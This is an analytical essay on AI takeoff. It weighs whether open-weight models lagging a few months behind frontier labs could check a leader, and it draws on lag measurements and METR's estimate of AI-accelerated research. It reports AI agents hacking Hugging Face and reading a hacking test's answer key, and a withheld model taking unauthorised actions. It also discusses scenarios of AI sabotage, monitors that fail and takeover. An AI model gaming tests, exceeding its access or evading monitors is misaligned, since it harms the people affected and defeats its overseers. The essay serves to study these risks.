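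Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin about hostility to open source and that building a single dominant AI was not the only path forward. His main objection was that the defender in Buterin's story would not exist. He thought a six-month lead would probably be too big to defend against, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy its opponents had missed or sabotage their defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

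Buterin had himself described the underlying problem in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is twice as powerful as another stays twice as powerful, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage increases. Growth in a software-only intelligence explosion would be faster than exponential, so a defender that started only slightly weaker would fall further behind.

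Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month delay seemed fine because building enough physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. The timeline in *AI 2027* supports this, since the AIs release their biological weapons in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the first superintelligence. If open-weight models stayed two years behind, one would match that first superintelligence in December 2029, before the attack, though the leading developer would have a more capable model by then.

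Kokotajlo answers that the contest would be over long before anyone built the weapons. He imagines OpenBrain spending 2028 buying up, joining or crushing its competitors, helped by AIs that are superhuman at politics. Resistance to hacking would not save France, for example, if it then had to fight a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. On this view, a rival or an open-weight developer has to act in the first months, while it is still free to train and publish models, which is also when a lag hurts most.

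A downloaded superintelligence might also side with other AIs against humanity, because nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. An older model could be safer, since *AI 2027* describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned and Agent-4 as working against its makers. OpenBrain also uses weaker models to monitor stronger ones, but by September 2027 Agent-3 is struggling to understand what Agent-4 is thinking, even though it is only six months older.

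### Help for people outside the labs

A weaker open model has already helped defenders against a stronger AI. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents were OpenAI models and that they read the answer key to a hacking test stored there. The security team tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. With it, the team went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

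To reconstruct what the attackers had done, GLM-5.2 only had to be available and good enough to read the logs. It didn't have to be as capable as the attackers. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, and the attackers were nowhere near superintelligent. Closed labs could also solve the problem by giving trusted defenders versions of their models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure.

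Open weights also let researchers outside the labs study a model's internals, retrain it and test ways of making it safer. Kokotajlo expects this research to come too late in a fast takeoff. Academics or small companies might discover in 2028 how to align a human-level AI, but by then OpenBrain's AIs would be far stronger and might be sabotaging the work. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to tell if an AI was aligned. Misaligned AIs would have to prevent people from learning this. He thought superintelligences could probably do so, but AIs only somewhat above human level might find it difficult. Research on open models before the takeoff could therefore still be useful, if its results carried over to the stronger models.

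Independent scrutiny has a similar limitation. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, a 2026 letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, argues that open-weight models cast "sunlight" on the technology and make it safer. But open weights only let outsiders examine the models that developers publish, and OpenBrain keeps the dangerous models in *AI 2027* to itself. Outsiders would need access to Agent-4 to examine it, which a lab or a government could grant without releasing its weights.

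## What has been measured so far: the lag, the pace of research and the withheld models

Alexander's claim holds only if open-weight models stay well behind while the leaders speed up. By December 2026, several groups had measured the lag and the leaders' pace. The lag is much shorter than Alexander assumed in 2025, but the leaders seem to be speeding up sooner than his co-authors had recently expected.

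### How far behind the open models are

Raschka measured how many days each major open-weight model came after the first publicly available closed model to score as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. The lag at release is therefore a fairer way to compare models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model of December 2026.

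Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months on average, or 8 points. The average lag in October 2025 was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Eight points is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A short lag can therefore mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly.

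The lag in hacking is longer. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this score falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), which puts the lag at six to seven months. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

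The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on two earlier open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

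The higher figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into on its own. One of them requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

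| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind released closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 |
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber index (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

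All of these figures are well below Alexander's "year or two". His estimate was too high even when he wrote it, at least for released models, since R1 had come out in January 2025 with a lag of about four months. His 2026 estimate of six months is much closer, though a little too long for capabilities other than hacking.

### Why benchmarks may flatter them

Many open-weight developers rely on distillation from stronger closed models. Distillation teaches a model to handle the kinds of problem that people often pose, which are common in benchmarks, but it may help less with long or unfamiliar work. The longer lag on AISI's networks fits this explanation. So does the lag of about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers can have prepared for.

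Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, with one attempt at each and about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Chinese models consistently trailed at hacking in American government tests, and The Decoder's article on those tests likewise suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's poor showing.

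A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A full attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Open models are also cheap enough that an attacker on a budget can try many more times with one. Allowing for all this, seven months seems a better guess than three for the lag on difficult work, though that is still well short of a year.

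### How fast research is going

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its historical rate, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

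Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the index understates their ability.

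Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from using its secrets to speed up their own work. Anthropic evidently believes that it has methods its followers lack and could use, which bears directly on the argument about open weights.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

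1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in researchers' work has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
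3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers may need to work about 10 times as fast just to maintain it.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times from AI, though Cotra stresses that this figure is very uncertain. People elsewhere reported much smaller gains in the spring. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and METR saw tentative reasons to think even that estimate was too high.

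In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, but it has since moved them sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup they place five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this speedup by November 2026 below 4%. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks.

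They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. But METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasts, so the forecasts do little to confirm it, and if METR is wrong, most of these dates are wrong too.

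### Reasons to doubt the speedup

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much AI contributed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli looks instead at the chips researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, and if Anthropic did so in proportion to their productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

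Tadepalli uses an equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing power, for example, research labour would have to be about 5.3 times as productive. If the company also doubled its computing power for research, labour would have to be about 3 times as productive.

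This would make a software-only explosion harder, though it still leaves AI with a substantial effect on the pace of research.

Another cause of faster progress is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. A new technique like this can raise the pace for a while without AI doing any of the research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

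Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work is the best evidence that a superhuman AI researcher may be further off. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, and all fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Both skills are central to AI research, but METR's estimate provides little evidence about them because it mainly covers tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) makes a similar point about complex real-world work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, though he still considers METR's central finding significant. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

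The evidence supports a real speedup at one leading company, but the speedup across the whole industry is probably less than twofold. The evidence does not yet show that this speedup will lead to further speedups, which *AI 2027* requires.

### Models that nobody outside can test

The table measures how far open-weight models lag behind released closed models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The public lag is three months, but the true lag is nine.

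The labs hold back some strong models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability, and sold a version with safeguards, called Fable. Withheld models also affect estimates of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could still argue from public models alone that ability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading hard to maintain.

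In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic would pause general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause widens the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, which makes the public lag misleading. Open-weight models can match Anthropic's last public model and appear to have caught up, even if its internal models are as far ahead as ever. The pause may also lengthen the true lag, because open-weight developers can't distill models they can't access.

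A pause on training, by contrast, shortens the lag. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If every leading lab did the same while the followers carried on, a four-month lag would shrink to about two and a half months. However, only Anthropic delayed, and it continued its smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggested that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

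Anthropic had paused training before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. Both companies were also releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but neither was stopping development altogether.

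Amodei, who can see the internal models of at least one lab, gives a rough estimate of the lag in his essay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It isn't clear whether he was counting unreleased models. If he was, the true lag is perhaps twice the public one, which puts Alexander's lower figure of a year at the edge of the plausible range and two years outside it.

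The same passage suggests that followers already influence the leaders. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and he opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years but thinks the American lead is far too short for the United States to manage one alone. The best open-weight models come from the Chinese companies in this race, so they limit how long an American lab thinks it can wait. This affects the balance of power somewhat, but it pushes the leaders to go faster and doesn't restrain what they could do with a superintelligence.

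### Pressure on open releases

Alexander expected fear of hacking to make developers hold back open models. Moonshot responded to that fear when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the launch post as unusually frank about how the company had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

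So Moonshot gave up a small part of a very large improvement. It published the weights less than two weeks after launch, and on Raschka's general index the model was closer to the frontier than the other open releases named above. Moonshot did not wait for the assurance against misuse that Alexander had imagined, which it could hardly have got because users can train the missing skills back in.

Governments have done less to open models than he expected. In the American debate, Amodei rejected a ban and called for testing instead, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Amodei also argued that open weights do not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. Critics answered that an open Chinese model had just helped Hugging Face against OpenAI's agents, and that the concentration of power was a greater danger. Amazon was still free to publish Ergo's weights on December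 1.

The American government first acted against a closed model, Fable, which it restricted soon after release, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A week before that release, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before the public gets them. Such waits lengthen the time a lab has a model to itself, and public measures of the lag don't include them. Alexander's later prediction, that a panic will follow billions of dollars of criminal damage, remains untested.

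### The sums with measured figures

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027. If open-weight models lag released models by four months, an open-weight equal would be downloadable in November 2027, one month before superintelligence in the race ending and five months before it in the slowdown ending. The lag of six to seven months measured for hacking would put it after superintelligence in the race ending. Either date could be wrong, because the model's danger lies in biology and none of the measured lags is for biology.

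Open models that lag by the same four months would be a weak check on OpenBrain. Even if the lag were measured against OpenBrain's internal models, the best open-weight model of December 2027 would only match the superhuman AI researcher OpenBrain had in August. It would speed up algorithmic research 25-fold, while OpenBrain's superintelligence would speed it up 2,000-fold.

The example of the widening gap assumed a leader working at five times the normal rate for six months. With a starting gap of 4 months in place of 12, and followers at the normal rate, the gap becomes:

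4 + 6 × (5 − 1) = 28 months of ordinary progress

The original result was 36 months, so cutting the starting gap by two-thirds shortens the final gap by less than a quarter. The followers' own speed affects the final gap far more.

| Followers' rate of progress | Gap after six months, in ordinary progress | Time since the leader was at the followers' level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28 months | 5.6 months |
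| Twice normal | 22 months | 4.4 months |
| Four times normal | 10 months | 2 months |

The last column shows the lag that a measurement like Raschka's would find if the leader released everything immediately. In the first row, that lag has grown only from 4 months to 5.6, even though the followers have fallen more than two years of ordinary work behind.

The measurements allow a rough estimate of how much the followers have sped up so far. If the leaders made two years of ordinary progress in the year to October 2026, as METR's estimate for Anthropic implies, and the lag went from three months to between three and four, then the lag at the end of that year was equal to six to eight months of ordinary progress. The gap therefore grew by three to five months of ordinary progress while the leaders advanced 24, so the followers advanced 19 to 21, or about 1.6 to 1.75 times the normal rate. Using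 METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.2 to 1.3 times the normal rate. In both cases the followers advanced at least about four-fifths as fast as the leaders.

This counts against the idea that followers stay at the normal rate while the leader accelerates. If they could still manage four-fifths of the leader's pace in a takeoff, they would be only two months behind, as in the last row of the table. But they managed it in a year when the labs were still selling most of their best models, which followers could distil. The estimate is also based on the public lag, so any growth in the labs' private lead would lower it.
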